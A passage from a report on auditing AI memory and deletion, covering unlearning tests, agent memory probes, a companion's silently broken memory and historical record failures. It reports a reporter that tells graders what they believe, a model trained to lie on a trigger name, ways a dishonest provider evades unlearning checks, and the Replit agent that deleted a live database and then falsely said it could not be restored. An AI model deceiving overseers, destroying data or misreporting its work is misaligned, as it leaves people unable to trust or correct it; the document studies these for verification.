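| Ben's allergy, which the system lost in a merge | Nothing | Penicillin | None recorded | Penicillin |

Staff can only grade answers by what they believe. On questions like the one about Ana, both reporters get full marks. On the question about Ben, staff would mark the direct translator wrong, so careless training would favour the human simulator. Leaving out every question that staff might be wrong about removes this bias, but then the training doesn't distinguish the two reporters.

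Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many remedies, including these:

- Better-informed people could do the grading. But then a reporter could learn to predict what the better-informed people would believe.
- Training could favour the simplest reporter. But as the AI system becomes more complicated, translating its knowledge becomes more complicated too, while people stay as easy to simulate as before.
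- Training could favour the fastest reporter, because a translator can look up what the system has already worked out. But finding the right item in a complicated system might take longer than simulating a person.
- The reporter could have to give consistent answers to related questions. But people's false beliefs can be consistent too.

They found a counterexample to each proposal. But they rejected a proposal if they could describe any plausible way for it to fail, so the counterexamples don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

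Some experimental evidence suggests that it often wouldn't. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, then trained simple detectors on the models' hidden states. The best detector closed 89% of the gap in accuracy scores between contexts where the model was truthful and contexts where it wasn't. On questions harder than any in its training, it closed 75%. However, the models' habit of answering wrongly was artificial, and good average performance would not be enough for a clinic to rely on a reporter for allergies.

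The clinic can look for a crude human simulator by planting records. A staff member enters a dose of 7 mg for an invented patient, while the people who grade the reporter believe the dose is 5 mg. If the reporter answers 5 mg, it is predicting what the graders believe. If it answers 7 mg, it could be reading the store or predicting what the person who planted the record believes.

Clinic staff can answer most questions about stored records by looking in the log or phoning the patient, but nobody at the clinic can look up whether any trace of a deleted record survives. A reporter's answer that "nothing remains" may therefore only repeat what staff expect.

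### Testing whether a model still holds deleted data

Suppose the provider trained a model on the clinic's records, and some patients then asked for their data back. The usual check is a *membership test*, which estimates whether a particular item was in a model's training data. Most of these tests rely on models' tendency to be more accurate and more confident on their training data.

Tests for whether data has been deleted from a model can fail badly. Huang, Li and Li (2021), in *EMA*, trained a classifier on five sets of 800 chest X-rays, then ran an earlier test on those five sets and two others that the classifier had never seen. Even with clean reference data, the test got all seven wrong. It marked the five training sets as removed and the two unseen sets as still present. The first error is the dangerous one for a clinic, because the clinic would tell patients that their scans were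 gone when they were not.

Huang and colleagues' own test got all seven right. It measures whether the model classifies each image correctly, how confident it is in the correct answer and how certain its prediction is overall. An image counts as memorised if it passes the threshold on any of the three. The default assumption is that the model has memorised the whole set, and the test reports the set as removed only if the results contradict this. A clinic should want that assumption because it puts the burden of proof on the provider.

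But evidence that some of the data is gone doesn't show that all of it is. Under the researchers' statistical test, three unfamiliar-looking images out of 800 are enough for a verdict of "removed". A provider that deleted ten patients' scans and kept the other 790 could therefore pass.

The clinic would also want to check individual patients, but the tests are weak at this. Huang and colleagues put the accuracy of the best methods at the time at about 70% per item. Suppose 1,000 patients ask for deletion and the provider ignores 20 of them. A test that is right 70% of the time, whether or not the data is there, would flag 14 of those 20, along with 294 of the 980 whose data is gone. The clinic would have 308 alarms to investigate and would still miss six of the ignored requests.

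### Removed knowledge that comes back

Retraining a large model without one patient's data is expensive, so researchers have developed *unlearning* methods, which adjust a trained model to remove particular knowledge. The adjusted model answers questions about that knowledge poorly, so the removal appears to have worked.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning had removed the knowledge. They took models that had supposedly unlearned a collection of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and asked about the others, which couldn't be inferred from the retraining set. On these other facts, the models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. The retraining hadn't supplied these facts, so they must still have been in the weights. In a clinic, a model that had supposedly unlearned its patients'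 allergies could name Ana's again after someone retrained it on Ben's.

To check unlearning, the data's owner can plant marked examples that teach the model an odd response to a particular trigger, then see whether the response disappears after the deletion request. Another check requires the provider to hand over a record of the retraining so that someone can repeat the steps. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024), Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed two procedures that a dishonest provider could use to get past both kinds of check while the model keeps information from the data it was supposed to forget.

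### Asking an agent to forget

Most of the clinic's records are in a store outside the model, where deletion should be easier. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a 2026 study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues from the business-software company Workday, tested this by probing an agent from outside. The researchers hid secret codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in users' past conversations. There were about 5.6 billion possible codes, so an agent that produced the right one must have got it from its memory. They asked for the code directly, asked the agent what it remembered about the user, and posed as developers who needed a memory dump. Then they had the system delete the code and asked again.

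These are the results for Google's Gemma 3 12B in 50 test cases with three codes each:

| What the memory holds | Codes recovered with no deletion | After deletion from the original records only | After deletion from the summaries too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' messages, word for word | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Key facts from each session | 21% | 21% | 0% |
| One sentence per session | 19% | 19% | 0% |

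According to the study's summary, deleting only the original record left copies recoverable in about 20% of cases. The rate was the same when nobody had deleted anything, so the other 80% of cases don't show that deletion worked. The system had mostly dropped the codes when it wrote its notes, and deleting the original record did not remove the codes that remained in them. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern for key facts, which were recoverable in 20% of cases before deletion and 22% after.

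Real records would probably survive more often than these codes. Condensing the memory made agents worse at recalling exact strings but hardly affected their recall of facts that can be paraphrased, and "rash after amoxicillin" can be paraphrased. The check for leftovers searched only for the exact code, so it would have missed a paraphrase.

Deleting the code from the summaries worked equally well whether the system rewrote the summaries, removed them or replaced the code with a "redacted" marker. The researchers report a confidence interval of zero to zero for these results, which is too narrow. By the 3/n rule for spot checks, finding no failures in 50 cases rules out only a failure rate above about 6%.

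When the system deleted only from the original records, it also left the old embeddings in place, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could recover the code from those. Vec2Text has recovered names from embeddings of hospital notes, so a provider could erase every word about Ana and still hold an embedding that reveals her name.

### Why finding nothing proves so little

The same study shows how often questions miss a stored record. With word-for-word memory, the secret code was always in the store, but the three kinds of question together recovered it in 47% of cases when the search gave Gemma one record at a time. With six records at a time, they recovered it in 90%.

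How much a failed attempt should reassure the clinic depends on this success rate. Let p be the chance, before the clinic asks, that the record is still there, and let s be the chance that asking would find it if it were. If the clinic asks and finds nothing, the chance that the record is still there becomes

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose the chance p that a record still exists is 10%. If a check that finds 90% of existing records (s = 90%) finds nothing, the chance falls to 1.1%. With a check that finds only 47%, it falls to 5.6%. If the only trace is an embedding that no question can detect, s is zero and the chance stays at 10%, however many questions the clinic asks.

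Refusals can also make s zero. In 100 cases with word-for-word memory, GPT-4o-mini never revealed a code to someone who posed as a developer, but it revealed one in response to 66% of direct requests. A clinic that had tried only the developer trick would have concluded that the memory was empty. Nikolaou and colleagues similarly point out that a decoder's failure to recover a text from hidden states doesn't mean the information is missing.

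### What stronger evidence would require

The clinic should first test whether its check works. It can ask the system about the record before requesting deletion. If the questions don't turn up the record then, failing to find it later is not evidence that it was deleted. The clinic can also ask the same questions about an invented patient whose record should stay. If the system can't answer those either after the deletion request, though it could before, it is probably refusing to answer or searching badly.

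Next, the clinic needs a list of everything the system derived from the record, including summaries, embeddings and backups. The clinic could build this list from links between each memory and its sources, like those in WikiTrace, but the list would omit any item the system hadn't linked.

The provider can prove that a record is absent from the current store. Suppose it sorts the records by patient number before it builds a Merkle tree. To show that patient 61,207's record is gone, it reveals the entries for patients 61,206 and 61,208 and proves that they are adjacent. If the records are sorted correctly, hers can't be anywhere else, and a proof over the whole snapshot can confirm the sorting. But the proof covers only records filed under her number, so it would miss her history if the system had merged it into her sister's record.

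The clinic could avoid hunting for such leftovers by having the provider build a new store from the log, leaving out her updates. Nothing in the new store could come from her record, as long as the system building it hasn't learned from the old store. The equivalent for a trained model is retraining without her data, which is expensive and is what unlearning is meant to avoid.

The old store would still exist until somebody destroyed it. If the clinic had encrypted each patient's records with a separate key and kept the keys itself, it could destroy a patient's key to make every encrypted copy of that patient's records unreadable, even in forgotten backups. However, the provider has to decrypt a record to search or summarise it, and could have saved a readable copy then. Neither the system's answers nor a proof about its current store can rule that out, so the clinic would have to rely on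 its contract and on inspections of the provider's machines.

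## Observations of deployed memory systems

In spring 2026, nine people at a Japanese company chatted for a month with an AI companion called Lita while two of its three long-term memory layers were broken. They rated its memory at or above the middle of the scale, and its developers discovered the fault only about four months later. A few simple counts would have revealed the fault within weeks without anyone reading a record, but published memory systems rarely keep the history needed to compute them.

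### How Lita's memory failed

Lita's developers, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), report their audit in *Where the Evidence Lives*. Lita ran in Slack, a workplace chat program, and could start conversations itself. Besides the last 20 turns of a conversation, it had three layers of memory:

- Long-term memory held up to 100 facts about each user.
- The user model held observations about each user's habits, with room for 12 per person.
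- The self-narrative held up to 50 notes on what Lita had "noticed" about itself.

The user model and the self-narrative were supposed to keep observations that recurred and eventually drop one-offs. Each new entry started with a confidence of 0.3, and the software compared it with existing entries. If it matched one, the software would raise that entry's confidence by 0.1 instead of storing a duplicate. When there was no more room, the software would delete the entry with the lowest confidence.

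But the comparison never found a match. It split each entry into words at the spaces and required at least three words in common. Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so the software treated every entry as one long word, and even two identical entries would have failed. Confidence stayed at 0.3 for every entry, so all were tied for lowest and the software discarded the oldest. The design also included a weekly consolidation, but nothing in the code started it.

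| Layer | Entries written | Entries kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 253 | 253 | 100% |
| User model | 402 | 106 | 26.4% |
| Self-narrative | 184 | 50 | 27.2% |

The user model discarded 73.6% of its observations, and it tended to discard a larger share for users who talked more. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the most talkative user and 10 of 15 about the quietest.

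The fault doesn't explain all of this loss. The logs cover ten accounts (the nine colleagues and one of the developers), so the user model had room for 120 observations in total. Unless some were merged, the system had to discard at least 282 of the 402 observations (70%). A working comparison would have merged repeated observations and kept the best supported ones, but nobody knows how many were repeats.

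Ikeda and Ishikawa tried to answer that question for the self-narrative by replaying its 184 writes with a language model judging which notes matched. The judge merged 47 notes under a loose rule, which merged any note that added nothing new about Lita, but only one under a strict rule, which required notes to record the same specific discovery. Two people who applied the loose rule to 100 pairs of notes agreed on 58, hardly better than chance. Correcting the judge's errors with the human labels raised the estimate from 26% of writes to between 38% and 63%, depending on whose labels they used. There is therefore no agreed figure for how many merges Lita should have made, but every version of the replay gave more than zero.

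### What users could notice

After the month, the nine colleagues filled in an anonymous questionnaire about their own experience and whether they agreed with statements from Lita's self-narrative. The researchers then compared the answers with the write logs and the source code. Ratings in this table are percentages of the scale, so 50% is the middle.

| Statement | Users' rating | What the researchers found in the logs and code |
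|---|---|---|
| Lita is sensitive to sound and rhythm | 72.2% | Words about sound in 18.2% of the messages Lita initiated and 3.5% of users' messages |
| Lita remembered what we talked about before | 66.7% | All 253 facts kept, 39 of them retrieved more than once |
| Lita understood my interests | 50.0% | Most observations discarded, none ever reinforced |
| Lita feels itself changing and growing through conversations with everyone | 1 of 9 agreed | No notes ever merged, no weekly consolidation |

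Ikeda and Ishikawa count the statements about sound and recall as supported. They conclude that the mechanism Lita was designed to use for the other two never ran, but leave open whether Lita understood or changed in some other way.

In the researchers' reading, people can check a companion's claims about its style, because they see its messages, and its claims about the relationship, because they take part in it. Its memory is harder to check. A user notices when Lita recalls something and may notice when it forgets (one complained that it brought up the same topic again, having forgotten their earlier conversation), but sees nothing when it discards an observation. The researchers suggest that users therefore credited the broken layers with some of the working layer's success.

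This is plausible, but the ratings can't establish it. Seven of the nine usually spent less than five minutes at a time with Lita, so they may have had too little contact to judge. People may also want a closer relationship before they agree that anyone understands them. "Felt that Lita understood me" scored only 24.1%, although that statement and the one about interests both depend most directly on the user model. Lita also still used the quarter of its observations that survived, so a middling score for understanding people's interests could have been accurate.

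The sample was also only nine people, all of whom worked with the developers, and none of them used a version with a working memory for comparison. Because the questionnaire was anonymous, the researchers couldn't check whether the people Lita had lost the most information about gave the lowest ratings. The evidence for the fault itself is much stronger, since it comes from complete logs and a few lines of code. The case also fits MEMAUDIT, where simulated users gave nearly the same ratings to assistants with and without a memory.

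Reading the records didn't expose the fault either, although users could list what Lita had stored about them at any time. In April, one of the developers had another AI model draft the questionnaire's statements from a copy of the self-narrative, then checked the statements against a newer copy, but didn't discover that nothing had ever merged. The notes in the copy were all genuine, and nothing showed that others were missing.

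### Four counts that need no reading

Ikeda and Ishikawa recommend that memory systems report four things as routinely as they report speed: writes, merges, final confidence and the share of entries retained. Here is what these would have revealed about Lita:

| Count | User model | Self-narrative | What an operator could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes | 402 | 184 | With room for 120 and 50 entries, at least 282 and 134 had merged or gone |
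| Merges | 0 | 0 | None had merged, so they had gone |
| Final confidence | 0.3 for every entry | 0.3 for every entry | Nothing had ever confirmed or contradicted an entry |
| Share retained | 26.4% | 27.2% | Almost three quarters of what Lita wrote was lost |

The number of writes would have been misleading without the store's capacity, because it looks like a sign of a busy, healthy system. The share retained is more useful when the operator breaks it down by user, since the average does not show the range from 20% for the most talkative person to 67% for the quietest.

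A count of zero merges is suspicious but doesn't prove a fault. By the 3/n rule for spot checks, no merges in 184 writes suggests a true rate below about 1.6%. A very strict comparison could merge that rarely, and the stricter judge in the replay merged only one in 184. The operator can find out whether there is a fault by submitting the same observation twice and checking that the number of merges goes up by one. Lita would have failed this test on its first day. A clinic could run it by reporting "rash after amoxicillin" twice for an invented patient.

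*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, reports failures in which counters of learning activity kept rising while the learned values stayed the same, with no error message. An operator who counted only how often Lita's software compared two entries would have seen hundreds of comparisons and no sign of a problem. The paper also cites an eight-week study of a production agent system in which people noticed most of the silent failures, while tests and audits caught fewer. The study could include only failures that somebody eventually found.

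Users can't work out how many entries a memory system holds by recalling what they asked it to save. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that users had asked for only 4.64% of them. The system made the rest automatically from ordinary conversation. A clinic that logs everything it submits still can't tell how many entries its system made from each submission, so it needs the provider's figures.

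Ikeda and Ishikawa had the write logs and the source code, far more access than most clinics get. But a provider would have little reason to withhold the four counts, because they contain no patient data and reveal nothing about how the software works.

The counts show whether a mechanism ran but not whether it did the right thing. If the system merges Ana's rash with her sister's penicillin allergy, the merge count goes up by one, as it would for a correct merge. The counts can also be wrong if the log they come from is wrong. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records of runs by AI coding agents and found that 33 had defects that would mislead a reader. Some records left out actions the agent had taken, and others attributed messages from the surrounding software to the AI model. One program, SWE-agent, produced 31 of the 33, while a simpler version of it produced none, so these defects seem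 avoidable.

### How rarely systems keep the history

Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 269 dealt with retrieving records and 200 with writing them. Only 88 dealt with auditing, 66 with forgetting and 27 with undoing the effects of a bad record. None reported how often such a repair succeeded or what resources it required. Most of the searches targeted the neglected topics, so the real imbalance could be larger. However, these figures count only publications, and a commercial product may keep logs that no paper mentions.

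Ding and colleagues also ran a small test of what memory systems record. They put seven systems through nine scripted situations, such as a deletion request or a permission that somebody later withdrew. The systems had 15 duties in all, such as reporting the current permission or a conflict between two people's instructions.

| System | Duties met, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Rule-based store built for the test | 15 |
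| Three systems that stored the raw text of events | 7 each |
| Imitation of Mem0, which extracts facts from text | 4 |
| Mem0 itself, in a local setup | 3 |
| No memory | 0 |

The systems that stored raw text could usually tell whether somebody had deleted a value, because a language model could infer this from the text. They failed where the answer required a record they didn't keep, such as a list of reversed actions. Extracting facts made the results worse because it dropped details the raw text contained. The system with no memory met none of its duties but passed all 41 checks for leaked information, which is a good reason to score duties and leaks separately.

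The rule-based store shows only that the duties can be met, since the researchers designed it around them. They used small language models of at most 8 billion parameters to read the stores, although the larger ones did no better than the smallest. They also didn't try adding the missing fields to the systems that failed. The low scores therefore apply to these setups, and a modest change might fix them.

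Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing how an agent arrived at a result. All seven memory systems they compared at least partially supported tracing what the system wrote and retrieved. None fully supported handling conflicts between memories or verifying a memory against its evidence. Some security tools do, but they monitor the memory from outside during a single run and keep no history afterwards. None of the 25 entries in the survey's benchmark catalogue tested the whole chain from source to memory to answer. The researchers assigned these ratings themselves, without an independent second coder.

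They also found no agreed way to measure whether a log is complete. Nobody can count a log's missing entries by looking at the log itself. They suggest running the agent in a test environment that records everything, then comparing that record with the log.

Logging memory operations is not technically difficult. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording every write, read, update and deletion, with the time, the trigger and the records involved. It notes that database engineers routinely use such logs to find and fix problems, but that this is "almost entirely absent in agent memory practice".

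*memorywire* (2026) proposes a common format for memory operations, in which each deletion, merge or approval adds a row to an audit log. Its software only adds rows, but anyone who can write to the file can still change or delete them. The next version is supposed to link the rows with hashes, which would expose an altered row if the operator keeps its own copy of the latest hash.

Outsiders can sometimes recover part of a memory system's history through European data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of their personal data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used copies collected from ChatGPT users. Searching the conversations for the system's confirmations that it had updated its memory yielded 2,050 entries. A user could compare entries recovered this way with the current list of memories to see which have since disappeared. This works only as long as the provider includes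 the confirmations in the copy.

### A store in plain text

An operator could avoid some of these problems by choosing a system whose records people can read. *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (Lacasse, Hatier and Baker, 2026) describes one. MOSS keeps every conversation as plain text and never alters it. A separate database holds a summary of each passage, with the date, the people mentioned and the topics. MOSS finds records without using embeddings.

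Suppose a clinic used MOSS and asked when Ana's warfarin dose last changed. A language model would decide what to search for, and software would turn that into an SQL query. The database would run the query without the model, so the same query on the same data would always return the same rows. If the results looked wrong, the model could try again, up to 15 times in the current version. MOSS logs every query, so someone investigating a wrong answer can rerun the search and see whether the query was bad or the record was missing, which is very hard to do with a similarity search.

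In MOSS, a language model chooses the query and may choose a different one next time. MOSS also answers most questions from the summaries without opening the original text, so a faulty summary can still produce a wrong answer. But the original remains available for comparison.

Lacasse and colleagues base their evidence for MOSS on their own experience. One scholar has used it daily since May 2025, and by June 2026 it held 110,183 conversation passages and a catalogue of 163,494 files. In that time it moved between four technical setups and worked with models from three companies, which is good evidence that the records don't depend on one provider. The database that makes its searches repeatable dates only from autumn 2025. Lacasse and colleagues say that failures are easy to diagnose, but they report no error rate and no comparison with another system, and they acknowledge that a single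 user's experience can't replace controlled tests.

Readable records help only if somebody reads them, and the 44 million tokens of conversation in MOSS would take about 2,200 hours to read.

People don't necessarily keep up with even much smaller stores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*, had 132 people build software with an AI agent and then rate how closely its stored memories matched what they wanted it to remember. The match was 66% for people who shared a plain text file with the agent, even though they could read and edit all of it. It was 78% when the agent managed its memory automatically, and 88% with MemoSync, which asks for approval before it stores anything. The researchers think participants lost track of the text file as it grew, although the median participant finished the whole study in just over two hours.

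In earlier interviews with 12 professional and academic developers, Zhang and colleagues found that 11 rarely looked at individual memories and that 10 typically checked them only when something had gone wrong. One developer opened the agent's memory list during the interview and found more than a thousand lines.

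## Case reports of trusted outputs and wrong records

In March 1973, auditors telephoned people listed as policyholders in the records of Equity Funding, an American life insurer. They reached 35, and only six confirmed their policies. Auditors had approved the group's accounts for years, relying on computer listings and paper files prepared by its staff. In later cases, people trusted the outputs of a power company's control room, a post office accounting system and an AI coding agent while something behind them was wrong.

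| Case | Records | What people trusted | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity Funding, exposed in 1973 | Insurance policies and customers' loans | Printed listings and paper files | About two-thirds of the insurance did not exist |
| North American blackout, 2003 | The state of power lines in Ohio | The absence of alarms | The alarm software had stopped |
| Horizon, 1999–2015 | The accounts of post office branches | The shortfalls that the software calculated | The software had bugs, so a shortfall might not be real |
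| Replit, 2025 | A company's live database | An AI agent's reports on its own work | The agent had deleted the data, then wrongly reported that nobody could restore it |

These cases can't be used to estimate how often records go wrong. They became public because something failed badly, so they leave out most of the checks that worked and all the errors that nobody found. Only the Replit case involves AI, so the other three are evidence about how people rely on records they can't read. But the cases include details that experiments usually lack, such as what staff who are hiding something do when an auditor asks for a file.

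### Equity Funding's invented policies

Equity Funding sold life insurance together with shares in mutual funds. A customer might buy $1,000 of shares and borrow $400 against them to pay the first year's premium, so the company kept records of both policies and loans. According to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion of insurance on its books at the end of 1972 was fictitious, as were $61 million, or 61%, of the loans.

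An insurer normally has no reason to invent policies, because each one is a promise to pay. But Equity Funding sold its invented policies to other insurers, which left it with about $80 in cash for every $100 of first-year premiums. *Those daring young con men of equity funding* (Robertson, 1973) explains that the company then had to pass on 90% of the premiums in each later year, although no customer was paying any. To hide the wrong records it already had, it had to keep increasing the share of its records that were wrong. If it raised the money by inventing more policies, and none of them lapsed, $100 of invented premiums in the first year would require about $113 of new ones in the second and $239 in the third.

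The auditors couldn't see the loan records directly, so staff printed a list for them. The list repeated the genuine loans until the total matched the company's main ledger, so about 20,000 customers' programmes appeared as 50,000. It left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. Every line still led to a genuine file with a signed promissory note. The repetition didn't look suspicious because three digits allow only 1,000 different numbers, so even an accurate list of 50,000 loans would have shown each number about 50 times.

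With full loan numbers, a modest sample would have exposed the duplicates. If each genuine loan appeared two or three times, 2,000 lines picked at random would contain about 64 pairs that referred to the same loan. The auditors did pick 2,000 loans to confirm with the borrowers, but according to Robertson, someone involved in the fraud got hold of the sample, used the computer to find the duplicates, and substituted other people's names and addresses. Some of these people were friends who sent back confirmations, perhaps without knowing what they were for. Hidden audits address the risk that someone will tamper with a sample in this way.

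Similarly, if an auditor picked a fictitious policy, staff forged the application, the medical report and the policy itself, or produced the file of a real policy that had ended. The company also had a small office where several young women, who seem not to have understood its purpose, created files for the invented policies. They were far from finished when the fraud came to light, so an auditor who picked a policy and went straight to the filing cabinet would often have found no file.

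An accounting firm working for an insurer that had bought some of the policies came close to discovering this. Early in 1971, it found problems, such as missing files, in more than 20% of its sample. The obvious next step was to ask the policyholders, but Fred Levin, Equity Funding's second most senior executive, had always forbidden this because it would "upset the salesmen". The accountants wrote to the salesmen instead and received 49 positive replies to about 66 letters. On their next visit, officials claimed to be too busy to help, and the accountants left and never came back. If a provider says it is too busy to answer a clinic's check, the clinic should treat the check as failed.

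#### How the fraud surfaced

A former employee, not an audit, exposed the fraud. Equity Funding fired Ronald Secrist in February 1973, and on 7 March he described the fraud to New York's insurance regulator and a securities analyst. Garrett (1973), in *Statement of the Honorable Ray Garrett, Jr*, gave a US Senate subcommittee the federal securities regulator's account of what followed. By 30 March, state examiners working in Equity Funding's offices had still not found a bogus policy. The federal regulator had already looked into a 1971 suggestion that the company was overstating its assets. It questioned three former employees, who reported no irregularities, and took the matter no further.

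#### Which checks would have worked

Calling policyholders would have been the quickest check. If the fake policies were of ordinary size, about two-thirds of all the policies were fake, so three picked at random would all have been genuine only about 4% of the time (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3).

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants explains that auditors hadn't considered calls to policyholders particularly useful, because insurers rarely exaggerate what they owe. Its committee also warned that calling the people on a list can't reveal a policy missing from the list. A clinic that samples from its own register can find patients missing from the AI system's store, but not patients the store has invented. To find those, it has to start from the store's list and look for the people.

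The auditors would also have needed to find the telephone numbers and addresses themselves. At the end of 1972, they tried to confirm with a Chicago bank that it held $24 million of the company's bonds. The conspirators had rented an office under a name very close to the bank's and had the request sent there, and one of them apparently signed it and sent it back. State examiners later visited the real bank and learned that it had never held the bonds.

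Another check would have needed no outside help. *How to audit a known fraud* (Grosman, 1976) describes the work of Touche Ross, the firm that took over as auditor after the fraud came to light. The company's ledger showed about $108 million of loans, but the individual loans in its computer file added up to only $43 million. The file was correct, while the ledger total and the list that staff had printed to support it were false. An auditor who had personally run the list, with names and full numbers, would have found the missing $65 million.

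The institute's committee concluded that the usual procedures, if properly applied, would probably have exposed the fraud, and it recommended no new standards for computer records. As part of the accountants' professional body, the committee had an interest in defending the profession's standards, but the gap between the ledger and the file supports its conclusion. A federal jury convicted three of the accountants in May 1975.

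Touche Ross then had to find out which policies were real. The conspirators had marked the fictitious ones with special department numbers and billing codes to tell them apart. Touche Ross didn't trust these codes, because someone might have changed them in the last days of the fraud, so it wrote to every listed policyholder. The codes proved largely accurate. According to Robertson, some employees had noticed years earlier that the company never sent bills to customers of the department that held the fake policies. Grosman was surprised by how many holders of genuine policies ignored the letters, despite the publicity. The clinic should therefore not assume that a patient doesn't exist just because they fail to reply.

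### The alarms that stopped in 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout left an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power, some of them for four days. It cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. The blackout began largely at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, where software collected readings from the grid and sounded an alarm when something went wrong. That afternoon the alarms stopped working. The operators didn't notice, and assumed from the silence that the grid was normal.

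The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's computer failures begin |
| 14:27 | A major line disconnects and reconnects; a neighbouring company reports it, but FirstEnergy's operator dismisses the report |
| 14:54 | IT staff start work on the servers, with no sign that they told the control room |
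| 15:05 | A major line fails while carrying 44% of its rated load |
| 15:08 | IT staff finish restarting the main server, but the alarms still don't work |
| 15:32 | A second line fails, at 88% of its rated load |
| 15:36 | The regional coordinator calls to warn what would happen if the second line failed, unaware that it already has |
| 15:41 | A third line fails, at 93% of its emergency rating |
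| 15:42 | An operator tells the IT staff that the alarms aren't working |

All three lines failed because they touched overgrown trees, so working alarms wouldn't have kept them in service. But the blackout didn't begin until a few minutes after 16:00, almost an hour after the first line failed, and operators had the authority to cut off some customers to protect the rest of the grid. According to the task force, they took no emergency action because they didn't know or understand enough about the state of the system.

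The operators could have read measurements sent directly from the equipment, but they didn't, because they expected an alarm if anything was wrong. During the afternoon they also received calls from a nuclear plant, customers, neighbouring companies and their own field staff. When a caller's report conflicted with their screens, they believed the screens. Staff at the clinic could easily make the same mistake if a nurse insists that she reported an allergy and the system shows none.

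The regional coordinator had data on the first failure but didn't recognise it. Its software showed that some switches had changed position, but nobody had yet set it up to work out from this that a line was lost. Staff discovered the failure that evening when they went through the log. In the terms used for the clinic's store, the record was intact but retrieval had failed. Schneier on Security similarly classes the blackout as a failure of processing, not storage. Hashing the readings would have confirmed that they were genuine, but it would not have alerted anyone to the failure.

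FirstEnergy said it learned about the first line during the call at 15:36. Investigators found no evidence in the control room's logs or transcripts that anyone there knew about it before the blackout. They could question the company's account only because those records existed.

The absence of an alarm is evidence that nothing is wrong only if the alarm would have sounded when something was. Because the software had stopped, the absence of an alarm was as uninformative as an empty result from a search that could not have found the deleted record.

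If the control room had triggered a harmless fault signal every five minutes, with a separate device to warn staff when no alarm followed, they would have learned of the alarm failure by about 14:19, 46 minutes before the first major line failed. This test has to run through the whole system to the operator's screen, because checking the server alone can mislead. FirstEnergy's main server was running again at 15:08, but its IT staff still didn't know that the alarms weren't working.

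The clinic can do the same with a planted record. Suppose its system is meant to warn staff when a new prescription conflicts with an allergy. Each hour, a script could prescribe amoxicillin for an invented patient with a penicillin allergy. If no warning appears, staff would know that a lack of warnings for real patients doesn't show their prescriptions are free of allergy conflicts.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

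The British Post Office provided an accounting system called Horizon, with support from the technology company Fujitsu. The people who ran local branches, called subpostmasters, entered each transaction, and Horizon calculated how much money the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster liable for the shortfall. Subpostmasters could see Horizon's figure but couldn't examine the system itself.

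According to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of data from the Post Office's Horizon software. The error surfaced when a group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), the High Court decided the questions about the software, including whether bugs could cause discrepancies in branch accounts. It found numerous problems with Horizon and ruled in the subpostmasters' favour, according to *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* by Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020). An appendix, the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the bugs, starting with a mismatch between receipts and payments, and the years in which they occurred. An Act of Parliament quashed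 the convictions in May 2024.

The law had made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament removed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law. This left a common-law presumption. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) quotes the commission's wording: courts "will presume that mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there is evidence to the contrary. The commission intended "mechanical instruments" to include computers.

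EWI (2025) explains that a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly. Whoever relies on its output must then prove that it was. But the evidence of a bug is usually inside the system, which the defendant may not be able to access. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office had argued for the change in the law and then didn't have to prove in court that Horizon was reliable. Subpostmasters who blamed the computer could not prove that it was at fault.

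The presumption can mislead a court even about a system that is almost always right. Suppose Horizon had wrongly shown a large shortfall in one branch account in every 1,000, and subpostmasters had stolen money in one in every 2,000. For every 10,000 accounts there would be ten false shortfalls and five thefts. The system would be right about 99.9% of accounts, yet two-thirds of the people it implicated would be innocent. (These rates are made up. Nobody knows the real ones.)

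Counting convictions would have given a reason to investigate Horizon. Mayer Brown reports 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, or about eight a year, and more than 50 a year afterwards. Anyone could have made this comparison without access to the software. The increase didn't prove that Horizon was wrong, because better accounting might also catch more thieves, so the next step would have been to trace a sample of shortfalls to their causes.

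Tests with known transactions could also have helped, but only on a large scale. By the rule of thumb for spot checks, a tester would need to check about 3,000 accounts to find a bug that corrupts one in 1,000. The best check on an individual shortfall would have been for the subpostmaster to keep a separate, complete record of the branch's transactions and have enough access to Horizon to compare the two line by line.

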